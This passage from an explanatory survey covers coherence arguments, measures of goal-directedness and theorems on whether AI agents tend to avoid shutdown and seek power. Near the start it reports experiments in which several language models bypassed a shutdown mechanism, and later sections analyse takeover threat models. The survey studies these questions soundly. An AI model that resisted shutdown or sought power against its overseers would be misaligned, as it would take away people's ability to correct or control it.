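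Thorstad is criticizing the use of the theorem in arguments about existential catastrophe, and the point is a good one against those arguments. They depend on agents that would ignore an emphatic warning, and the difficulty of aligning an agent perfectly doesn't show that it would be that indifferent to people. But when humans make a request of an agent that cares only about paperclips, it learns that they disapprove, which needn't lower the number of paperclips it expects. Thornley designed POST as a safeguard against such agents. Thorstad's version also has the human move first, so it doesn't cover an agent that can act early enough to stop anyone from asking.

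Experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, suggest that the wording of a request matters a great deal. Schlatter's team gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. However, as Benavoli and colleagues note, most of Schlatter's models resisted more when the instruction to allow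 shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to take priority over what users write. The experiments tested 2025 models on harmless work, so they show that instructions can change this behaviour, but not whether instructions would restrain an agent with a strong reason to keep going.

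## What counts as an outcome

The drinker who pays a penny each time to swap tea for milk, milk for coffee and coffee for tea has wasted three pennies only if the last cup of tea is the same outcome as the first and the swapping has no value in itself. Every money pump depends on a similar judgement. The VNM axioms apply to any list of outcomes, and if the list is detailed enough, any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Step 4 of the coherence argument would then be true, but it wouldn't help predict what an agent will do.

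### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for such a utility function. Let each outcome be a complete history of what the agent observes and does. Take the agent's actual policy π, and award a point for every step at which the agent does what π would do:

U(history) = the number of steps t at which aₜ = π(hₜ).

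In the ten-step task described earlier, an agent that follows π scores 10 whatever it observes. No policy can score more, so π maximizes expected utility. The same argument applies to all 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies in that task, including the policy of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches.

The recipe needs a fix if the agent can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the robot's battery dies after five twitches, but the robot could spend its first step plugging itself in and then twitch 99 times. Plugging in would score 99 instead of 5, so U must award nothing after the first departure from π to make the original policy best again. The twitching robot then maximizes U perfectly, but it doesn't act as if it wanted to twitch as much as possible. A robot that wanted that would look for a charger and might resist anyone who tried to unplug it.

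A robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator also maximizes expected utility, but only if every movement it might make has the same utility.

Shah concludes that coherence alone doesn't make an agent goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of steering towards some result. He objects only to inferring that a system has goals because it is intelligent, and leaves open whether people will choose to build goal-directed systems.

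The axioms still restrict preferences among lotteries over histories. For example, an agent that penalizes variance violates independence however detailed the histories are. But a utility function constructed to fit the agent's behavior only has to fit one choice, the policy the agent follows out of those available to it. An observer who sees only that choice can never show that the agent violates the axioms.

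### Redescribing the circle

Grace gives an everyday case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend some time in Paris. The drinker could likewise say that an afternoon of swapping drinks was worth three pennies.

The drinker doesn't even have to enjoy swapping. It is enough to describe each drink by what the drinker turned down to get it:

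| Choice | Utility of the drink taken | Utility of the drink refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | tea instead of coffee: 1 | coffee instead of tea: 0 |
| Coffee or milk | coffee instead of milk: 1 | milk instead of coffee: 0 |
| Milk or tea | milk instead of tea: 1 | tea instead of milk: 0 |

There are now six outcomes rather than three, and the preferences no longer form a cycle. To get the cycle back, we would have to know that the drinker finds "tea instead of coffee" as good as "tea instead of milk". We can't test this by offering the drinker a choice between them, because someone choosing between two cups of tea isn't turning down coffee or milk.

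The same method lets people maximize expected utility while making Allais's choices, which are to take the certain million in one case and the small chance of $5 million in the other. Nothing, $1 million and $5 million still have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, but "nothing, after turning down a certain million" becomes a separate outcome with a utility of −10. The gamble in the first choice is then worth 0.2 + 0.89 − 0.1 = 0.99, just less than the certain million, which is worth 1. In the second choice nobody turns down a certain million, so the chance of $5 million is worth 0.2 and the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11.

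Some redescriptions are reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can defend these preferences by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

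In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticizes attempts to use this reply to protect transitivity from counterexamples. Broome worries that if the reply is always available, transitivity rules out nothing. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this test, Maurice may be able to use the reply, since a person can reasonably mind being a coward. The drinker can use it only if there is some reason to care which drink the tea replaced.

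This gives the axioms content again, but someone now has to decide which preferences are rational before applying the axioms. Broome uses this argument against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the Humean view on the grounds that decision theory assumes the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether the description is good.

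Broome's rule is more useful for judging people than for predicting machines. A robot that values its twitches for their own sake may be irrational by Broome's standard, but it loses nothing it cares about, so no money pump gives it a reason to change. Anyone who expects advanced AI to have more ordinary preferences needs a different reason, such as how developers train it.

### Three outcome spaces

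Writers on AI mostly use one of three kinds of outcome: the final state of the world, the history of states the world passes through, or the history of the agent's own actions and observations.

The delivery robot shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose it does the opposite of what the sign by the lift says, which gives a 0.08 chance of a fast delivery, a 0.74 chance of a slow one and a 0.18 chance of getting stuck. If these three results are the only outcomes, with utilities f, s and k, this policy is at least as good as always taking the lift and always taking the stairs only if

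0.74s ≥ 0.72f + 0.02k and 0.26s ≤ 0.08f + 0.18k.

Both can hold only if k is at least f, so we learn that the robot likes getting stuck at least as much as delivering quickly. But if the outcomes also record what the sign read and which way the robot went, the robot may just prefer to defy signs, and we can't infer how much it likes getting stuck.

| Outcomes | What the agent can care about | What it can't care about | What coherence rules out |
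|---|---|---|---|
| Final world states | How things end up | The route, and anything that leaves no trace | Steering towards A rather than B from one place and B rather than A from another, unless they are equally good |
| State histories | The route as well, and how long each state lasts | Actions that make no difference to any state | Strictly preferring one of two actions that lead to the same states |
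| Action–observation histories | Everything it does and sees | Facts that never affect what it observes | No deterministic policy |

*A simple toy coherence theorem* uses the first kind of outcome, so its theorem can rule out a robot's inconsistent moves between rooms. Utility functions over state histories can justify many more policies, though chance still excludes some. Suppose a robot can toss a parcel in three ways, which get it onto a shelf with probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and the states record only where it lands. The 50 per cent toss can never be the only best choice. If outcomes are action–observation histories, it can be, because the utility function can assign value to the toss itself. Turner finds that utility functions over these histories have no general tendency to favour power-seeking (see *Counting which achievable lotteries most utility functions favour*).

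The boundaries between the three also depend on how much detail a state contains. If the final state includes the robot's memory of everything it did, a utility function over final states can assign high utility to any history the memory records. Utility over final states, the first row of the table, therefore restricts behaviour only if the states are fairly coarse. But coarse states leave out much that people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise or shared a treat by a fair toss. A commenter on *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* identifies the choice of outcomes as the key issue and sees a problem with using states to model a series of decisions.

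According to the same comment, utility functions were originally meant to describe a set of preferences compactly. Shah's recipe fails at this, because writing down U requires writing down the entire policy first. "It wants the parcel upstairs" is much shorter than a list of what the robot would do after each of 2,046 sequences of observations, and it also applies in other buildings. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that fixed rules can be short too, so simplicity alone can't settle the matter.

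### Resources as a missing premise

Yudkowsky's examples all concern what someone ends up with. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. The essay states that this is a loss if apples have some positive value to her. The argument also requires that Alice not care about the trading itself or about which apples she has. In the hospital example, Yudkowsky explicitly states that the theorem requires Robert not to care about money at all.

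On this reading, the essay makes a conditional claim that Shah's recipe doesn't refute. If an agent values a resource only for what it can get with it, and there is something it wants more of, then wasting the resource means getting less of what it wants. That condition is a reasonable premise about money, energy and computing time in many real systems, but it concerns what the agent cares about, which the axioms don't determine. Shah's objection therefore succeeds against an argument that derives dangerous goals from intelligence by mathematics alone, but has little force against someone who states and defends the premise.

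### Grace's three routes

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function, but argues that coherence can still make a difference. Coherence supports predictions if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. An agent may also be incoherent given its actual preferences, even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one is happy sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a software assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the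 start and can't attend the classes. Perhaps the assistant's goal was exactly this sequence. But if its goals are to get a good membership and save money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

Incentives to become coherent could change behaviour in three ways. In the first, the agent reforms itself. Grace expects it to become a less conflicted version of what it was. For example, if it is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop a desire for some intricate sequence of purchases. This is plausible for agents that have something like internal preferences and meet the conditions for self-repair given earlier, but it doesn't change the agent's own outcome space. As Grace says, an agent that values red balls at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is under no obvious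 internal pressure to change, because it isn't incoherent. The same would be true of a robot that sincerely valued its twitches.

The second route depends on whatever produces the agent, such as a designer or a selection process that rewards success. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better, so you have a reason to change it. The outcomes that count here are the designer's. A training environment that scores only results will give a low score to a policy that wanders in circles, even if the policy is perfectly coherent over histories. This is the most important of the three routes for AI because it can supply the premise about resources that the axioms leave out. But developers can score conduct as well as results, and as Levine warned, a trained agent may not adopt what its training rewarded.

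The third route is competition, in which coherent agents beat incoherent ones. Competition probably favours agents that don't waste resources, whatever else they value, but it's less clear that it favours agents with a single fixed utility function. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* offers economies as a possible counterexample. Someone who cares a great deal about a possible flood spends money preparing for it, and so has less influence over the economy if the flood never comes. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes the economy's preferences about what happens if there is no flood, which violates independence. Economies still become better at producing things over time.

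Grace also argues that coherence tends to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it has less effect than one that consistently does either. Grace treats this as a plausible guess and doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People, for example, still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

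### Caring about the future and about conduct

In a comment on the same essay about VNM agents, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggests asking what an agent cares about instead of whether it is like a VNM maximizer. An agent may care about the future and also about how it acts now, such as whether it is honest or follows norms. Byrnes thinks any intelligent agent must care about the future to some extent, because one that didn't would look mechanical. He worries about agents that care only about the distant future.

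An agent can care about both the final state and its own conduct and still be VNM-coherent. Its utility for a history could be the value of the final state minus 5 for every lie it tells. Some people expect that as such an agent became smarter, its concern for the future would override its concern for its conduct, even if the first was weak and the second strong. Byrnes has seen no good argument for this. One suggestion is that honesty and virtue become hard to define when an agent thinks about them carefully, while facts about the future don't. Byrnes isn't persuaded, and expects many kinds of desire to survive reflection. An agent deciding whether to stop caring about honesty evaluates the plan by its current preferences, which include honesty.

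Concern for the final state can also outweigh concern for conduct in a simpler way, without any change in preferences. If lying lowers an agent's utility by 5, the agent won't lie to improve the final state by 3, but it will lie to improve it by 300. The more an agent can achieve, the more often it will face stakes high enough to outweigh the lie. A finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction has the same problem (see *Agents without complete or continuous preferences*). An agent can avoid it if its concern for conduct grows with the stakes or always comes first.

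Byrnes also concedes that, other things equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. He calls it self-evident that agents like the first will outcompete the others, if that means having more effect on the distant future. Someone replying to his comment doubts that they would outcompete the others in the ordinary sense. An agent that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might find it useful to create researchers who love mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. Much of the future would then belong to agents that don't share its single goal.

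### Measuring goal-directedness

Even if every policy fits some utility function, we can still ask how much a particular one helps us predict what a system does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But if it's a good idea for you to model something as an expected-utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

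MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfectly competent, they treat it as Boltzmann-rational, choosing each move d with a probability P(d) proportional to exp(β · EU(d)). Here β is one divided by the temperature, and it measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. Among all the policies that get the cheese equally often, this is the most random one, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse. The goal-directedness of the mouse is the average of

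log P(d) − log(1/n)

over its actual moves, where n is the number of possible moves and β takes whatever value makes the average highest. The second term is the score of a blind guess, so the measure is the improvement over guessing.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the predicted probability under the best β is also 80 per cent. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the −0.69 for a blind guess.

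| Behaviour | Goal-directedness towards the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because β can be negative and always avoiding the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a utility function whose value it can't affect.

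When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues choose some variables and search for the utility function over them that best predicts the agent's behavior. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind pushes it around. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, an optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest goal squares, as an agent that wanted only those squares would.

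The measure avoids Shah's trivial utility functions by leaving the system's actions out of the chosen variables. Including them would give every deterministic policy the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would mean little. The twitching robot gets the maximum if the variable is its twitches and zero if the variable is anything its twitches don't affect. The measure still depends on the choice of outcome space, but it makes that choice explicit, and MacDermott and colleagues describe it as measuring the evidence that a given set of variables provides. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

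Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Their best argument is that the same behaviour can fit goals of different granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese in the grid may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. Someone who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. They also object that the mathematics becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as when two mice each decide where to go by guessing what the other will do.

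Some of their other cases are weaker. They object that when the grid has no cheese, every behaviour scores zero, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. But zero is the right score for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's movements give no evidence about cheese. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a method for a related problem, confusing what a system wants with what it can do. Their method first estimates the system's abilities, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

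Looking inside the system may not remove the ambiguity either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They infer that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognize it. However, the earlier work they criticize looked at networks' activity rather than their raw weights, so the experiment is limited evidence against that approach.

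Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, but accept that it can still be useful. MacDermott and colleagues could agree with most of this. An observer has to choose the variables, but once the variables, environment and policy are fixed, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it. Someone who worries that an AI system will block its administrators' access to a server can choose that access as the variable without knowing whether the system wants to keep people out, to go on running or to finish its work.

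## Counting which achievable lotteries most utility functions favour

According to step 5 of the coherence argument, most utility functions give an agent more expected utility if it has more resources and keeps running. There are infinitely many utility functions, so this claim needs a definition of "most". Turner and colleagues define it by reassigning a utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each option. This requires knowing the achievable set C but not the agent's actual utility function, so it can be done even for an AI system whose goals are unknown.

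### Pac-Man with six utility functions

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man, reduced to a single decision. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. C therefore contains three lotteries, each giving one of these outcomes for certain.

Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, but we don't know which outcome has which. There are six possible assignments. Death has the highest utility in two of them, the cherry in two and the apple in two, so an expected-utility maximizer goes right in four of the six.

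Other values give similar results. Death is best in only one of the three ways to assign 10, 0 and 0. Of the three ways to assign 10, 10 and 0, death ties with a fruit for best in two, and the two fruits tie for best in the third.

### Orbits, copies and the counting proof

The orbit of a utility function u contains every utility function that assigns u's values to the outcomes in some order. If there are three outcomes and u gives each a different value, the orbit has six functions. With ten such outcomes, it has 3,628,800.

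Let A and B be two sets of lotteries in C, and let p(B | u) be the probability that an agent with utility function u chooses a lottery from B. B beats A "for most utility functions", by a factor of n, if in every orbit

The number of functions with p(B | u) > p(A | u) is at least n times the number with p(A | u) > p(B | u).

Functions that make A and B equally likely don't count towards either side. For Pac-Man, A contains only death, B contains the cherry and the apple, and n is 2.

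We can find n without going through every orbit by looking for copies of A inside B. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes in pairs, φ₁ to φₙ, such that each φᵢ turns A into a set Bᵢ inside B and leaves the other copies unchanged. For example, swapping death with the cherry turns certain death into a certain cherry and leaves the apple unchanged. Swapping death with the apple gives the second copy.

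The theorem states that if B contains n copies of A, and each of the swaps leaves C as a whole unchanged, then B beats A for most utility functions by a factor of n. The proof matches each function that favours A with n functions that favour B:

1. If we swap outcomes in both the lotteries and the utility function, every expected utility stays the same. A rule that depends only on expected utilities therefore chooses Bᵢ under the swapped function φᵢu exactly as often as it chose A under u, and chooses A as often as it chose Bᵢ. This is where the proof needs C to stay the same, since otherwise the agent would be choosing from a different set.
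2. If u favours A over B, it also favours A over Bᵢ, which is only part of B. So φᵢu favours Bᵢ over A, and therefore B over A.
3. The new functions are all different. Under φᵢu, the agent chooses Bᵢ more often than any other copy, so two different swaps can't produce the same function. A single swap can't send two functions to the same one either, because swapping back recovers the original.

With the utilities in the order death, cherry, apple, the function (10, 5, 0) favours death. The two swaps turn it into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). The other function that favours death, (10, 0, 5), becomes (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). These four results are the functions that favour survival.

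Turner and colleagues proved a version of this with n = 1 for optimal policies. They conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved the conjecture.

Counting the options on each side is not enough to predict which side most utility functions favour; the condition on C must also hold. Suppose Pac-Man can still reach the cherry for certain, but can get the apple only through a gamble that gives the apple with probability 0.4 and the cherry otherwise. Going right still offers two options and going left only one. But under (5, 0, 10), death is worth 5, the cherry 0 and the gamble 4, so Pac-Man goes left. Death is now best for three of the six functions, the cherry for two and the gamble for one. The theorem doesn't apply because swapping death with the cherry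 would turn the gamble into one between death and the apple, which isn't in C.

### Agents that don't maximize

Step 1 of the proof does not assume that the agent wants high expected utility, so Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorem to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under four such rules. The Boltzmann-rational agent has a temperature of 1, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

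| Utilities of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The first three rules favour survival under four of the six functions. The satisficer favours it under only two and is equally likely to live or die under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the functions favour survival under every rule, which is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because at least twice as many functions favour survival (two) as favour death (none).

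Two-thirds is correct as an average, since adding up any column and dividing by six gives a survival probability of 2/3. An agent that ignored its utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive two times in three. The number therefore reflects how many outcomes require Pac-Man to survive, and has little to do with how the agent chooses between them.

The agent must be able to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random would go left half the time, and would eventually die in a longer maze. One that could reach whatever destination it picked would usually have to avoid the ghost first.

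The theorem does not apply to some decision rules. For example, if Pac-Man goes left whatever its utility function is, swapping utilities will not make it go right. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from A to B, and they expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Being able to train an agent to do many different tasks makes a method useful.

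### Shutdown and power

In a Markov decision process, the outcomes are states and the lotteries are rescaled visit distributions. Designers usually model shutdown as a single state that the agent never leaves, so shutdown contributes only one visit distribution. If the agent can enter a room and move between several states there, the distributions it can achieve in the room often include a copy of the shutdown distribution along with others. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

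They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get starting from s, and E is an average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one room where the agent can settle has a power of 1/2. With a choice of two rooms the power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

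More power doesn't always make an action optimal more often. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The more powerful state can be a detour. Suppose a robot can go north and settle in any of three rooms, or go north-east and reach only two of them, but sooner. If it cares a little about time, it will go north only when the third room is its favourite, which happens one time in three.

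The theorem also doesn't show that agents will accumulate resources or harm people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power in their sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to show that agents seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control, and that they don't mind this enough to stop.

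### The same count for coherent preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets us apply the count to preferences instead of utility functions. Given a preference relation and a swap φ, we can define a new relation that ranks L above M exactly when the old one ranks φ(L) above φ(M). If the old preferences have the utility function u, the new ones give each outcome o the utility u(φ(o)). The VNM axioms don't refer to any particular outcome, so the new preferences satisfy them whenever the old ones do. For example, swapping tea and milk in the drinker's preferences gives coherent preferences with utilities of 0 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 1 for milk.

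Each orbit of utility functions therefore corresponds to an orbit of VNM-coherent preferences, and the same share of each favours survival. Turner concludes that where the theorem applies, an agent's coherence is some evidence that it prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. But most of this evidence comes from knowing that the agent can reach many outcomes, and from assuming that it might equally well have had any of the other preferences in the orbit. The axioms contribute less, since an agent that picked a destination at random would survive just as often.

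When the outcomes are histories of the agent's own actions and observations, the tendency disappears. For example, suppose a game without chance lasts ten steps, the player presses one of five buttons at each step, and the history includes any buttons pressed after the player's character dies. Each first press then has 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible continuations. We can swap all the histories that begin with one button for those that begin with another without changing C, so every first press is optimal for equally many utility functions, even if it kills the character at once. Knowing that an agent is coherent over these histories therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do, as we would expect from the triviality objection (see *What counts as an outcome*).

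Changing what counts as an outcome can reverse the prediction. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If utilities are assigned to the actions themselves, the utility functions that favour one of the other four actions outnumber those that favour climbing down by 4 to 1. If utilities are assigned to the situations the player can reach later, and the player dies unless it climbs down, most utility functions favour climbing down.

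### Are all the goals in an orbit equally likely?

To turn a count into a prediction, we need to know how likely each utility function is. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and no function that favours A is more than k times as likely as any of its n swapped versions. Then the agent is at least n/k times as likely to favour B as to favour A. If A is shutdown and B contains two copies of it, shutdown can be the likelier choice only if training makes some functions that favour it more than twice as likely as one of their swapped versions. With 500 copies, the ratio would have to exceed 500. A large set of options can therefore outweigh a small bias in training, but training may produce a very large bias.

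Thorstad argues that counting utility assignments is often a poor guide to how easily an agent could have had different values. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime is best under three-quarters of the possible assignments instead of half, but Thorstad is no more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, an agent trained to accept shutdown isn't lucky to have learned this just because most rearrangements of its utilities would make it refuse. The model doesn't include training or the learning of values, so we can't use it to tell how easily the agent could have had different ones.

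This is a strong objection to equal weights, because people and trained networks don't learn a separate value for every outcome. Someone who dislikes hurting people will dislike a new way of hurting them. The difference matters in Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of Montezuma's Revenge. If every possible final screen has its own utility, leaving the first room beats staying by a very large factor, because far more screens are outside it. In a more realistic version, the reward adds up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is holding, so we can rearrange only these four values. For an agent that can explore three more rooms, Turner and Tadepalli then show only that leaving wins at least as often as staying.

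The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. If four different ghosts could kill Pac-Man and each death counted separately, death would be the best choice for four out of six utility functions. Thorstad uses this to design a trap called Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland and make it large enough, most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can neutralize agents by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally and treat going there much like being switched off. Thorstad finds the second possibility more plausible, and it means we can't predict an agent's choices by counting states.

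Turner has suggested that if simpler utility functions are more likely, instead of all being equally likely, most of the probability might go to ones that favour power, even when the outcomes are whole histories. A simple goal often rewards having more of something, and an agent that stays in operation can keep collecting it. This is a better reason for concern than the number of rearrangements, but it rests on a conjecture about what kinds of goals training produces.

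Rejecting equal weights doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than letting itself be shut down. As evidence that models understand morality, Thorstad reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This refusal is better evidence of what GPT-4o knows than of what it would do, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else, as Turner (2022) had already replied to this kind of argument in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

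### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what the AI would then do. Each possible world gets a random value, independent of the others and equally likely to be above or below a common average. The worlds include what the AI chose, so it may care about its actions as well as their results.

In a single choice between two acts, each act is equally likely to have the higher expected utility. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the random values, with weights that add up to zero, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. If an agent must choose between switching itself off and one particular plan for staying on, each is therefore equally likely to be the better choice.

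Gallow does find three biases:

- *Leaving less to chance.* Averaging over many worlds brings an act's expected utility closer to the common average, so an act with a certain result is more likely to be the best one. Suppose the random values follow a bell curve, and the agent can choose one certain result or either of two gambles, each of which is spread evenly over four worlds. The certain result is best about 40 per cent of the time, and each gamble about 30 per cent. For the same reason, the certain result is also the most likely to be the worst.
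- *Keeping its desires.* Suppose an agent that keeps its current desires can choose between prizes a and b, while one that changes them will certainly choose a. Keeping them is the better choice if either of two worlds is better than a third. If the three values come from the same distribution, this happens two times in three.
- *Having more choices later.* Suppose the agent can take a prize today or wait for one of four others. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it has four chances in five of preferring one of the later prizes, so it will probably wait.

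The third bias is the tendency that Turner and colleagues count, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin by playing, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. In this game the safe option ends the agent's choices, whereas outside it, being switched off usually does. The example still shows that we can't infer a preference for survival without looking at the particular decision. Gallow also points out that people present an agent with many choices, so a world without people might offer it fewer.

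These biases don't make any particular act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default.

### When one agent has more power than another

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the idea that agents seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. An agent chooses between two situations that each offer a set of lotteries. The agent's utility function is random and must satisfy three conditions: every rearrangement of its values is equally likely, no range of values has zero probability, and there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike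 in Gallow's model, the values for different outcomes needn't be independent.

| Lotteries in the second situation | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| They include all those in the first, and more | More likely to choose the second |
| They surround those in the first on every side | Almost certain to choose the second |
| They include a relabelled copy of those in the first | At least as likely to choose the second |
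| They surround a relabelled copy of those in the first | More likely to choose the second |

The second result is the strongest. If the agent's favourite lottery from the first situation lies strictly inside the second set, the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It therefore prefers the second situation whatever its utilities are, and would accept a small enough risk of something bad to get there. This partly answers an objection by Gallow, who notes that a billion dollars would help with most people's aims, but that few people try to get it because of what they would have to give up. Some increases in power are worth a small sacrifice to every agent, though how large a sacrifice depends on the agent's utilities.

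But Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations can predict the choices of random agents in this way. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first situation lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Best expected utility in the first situation | Best expected utility in the second |
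|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

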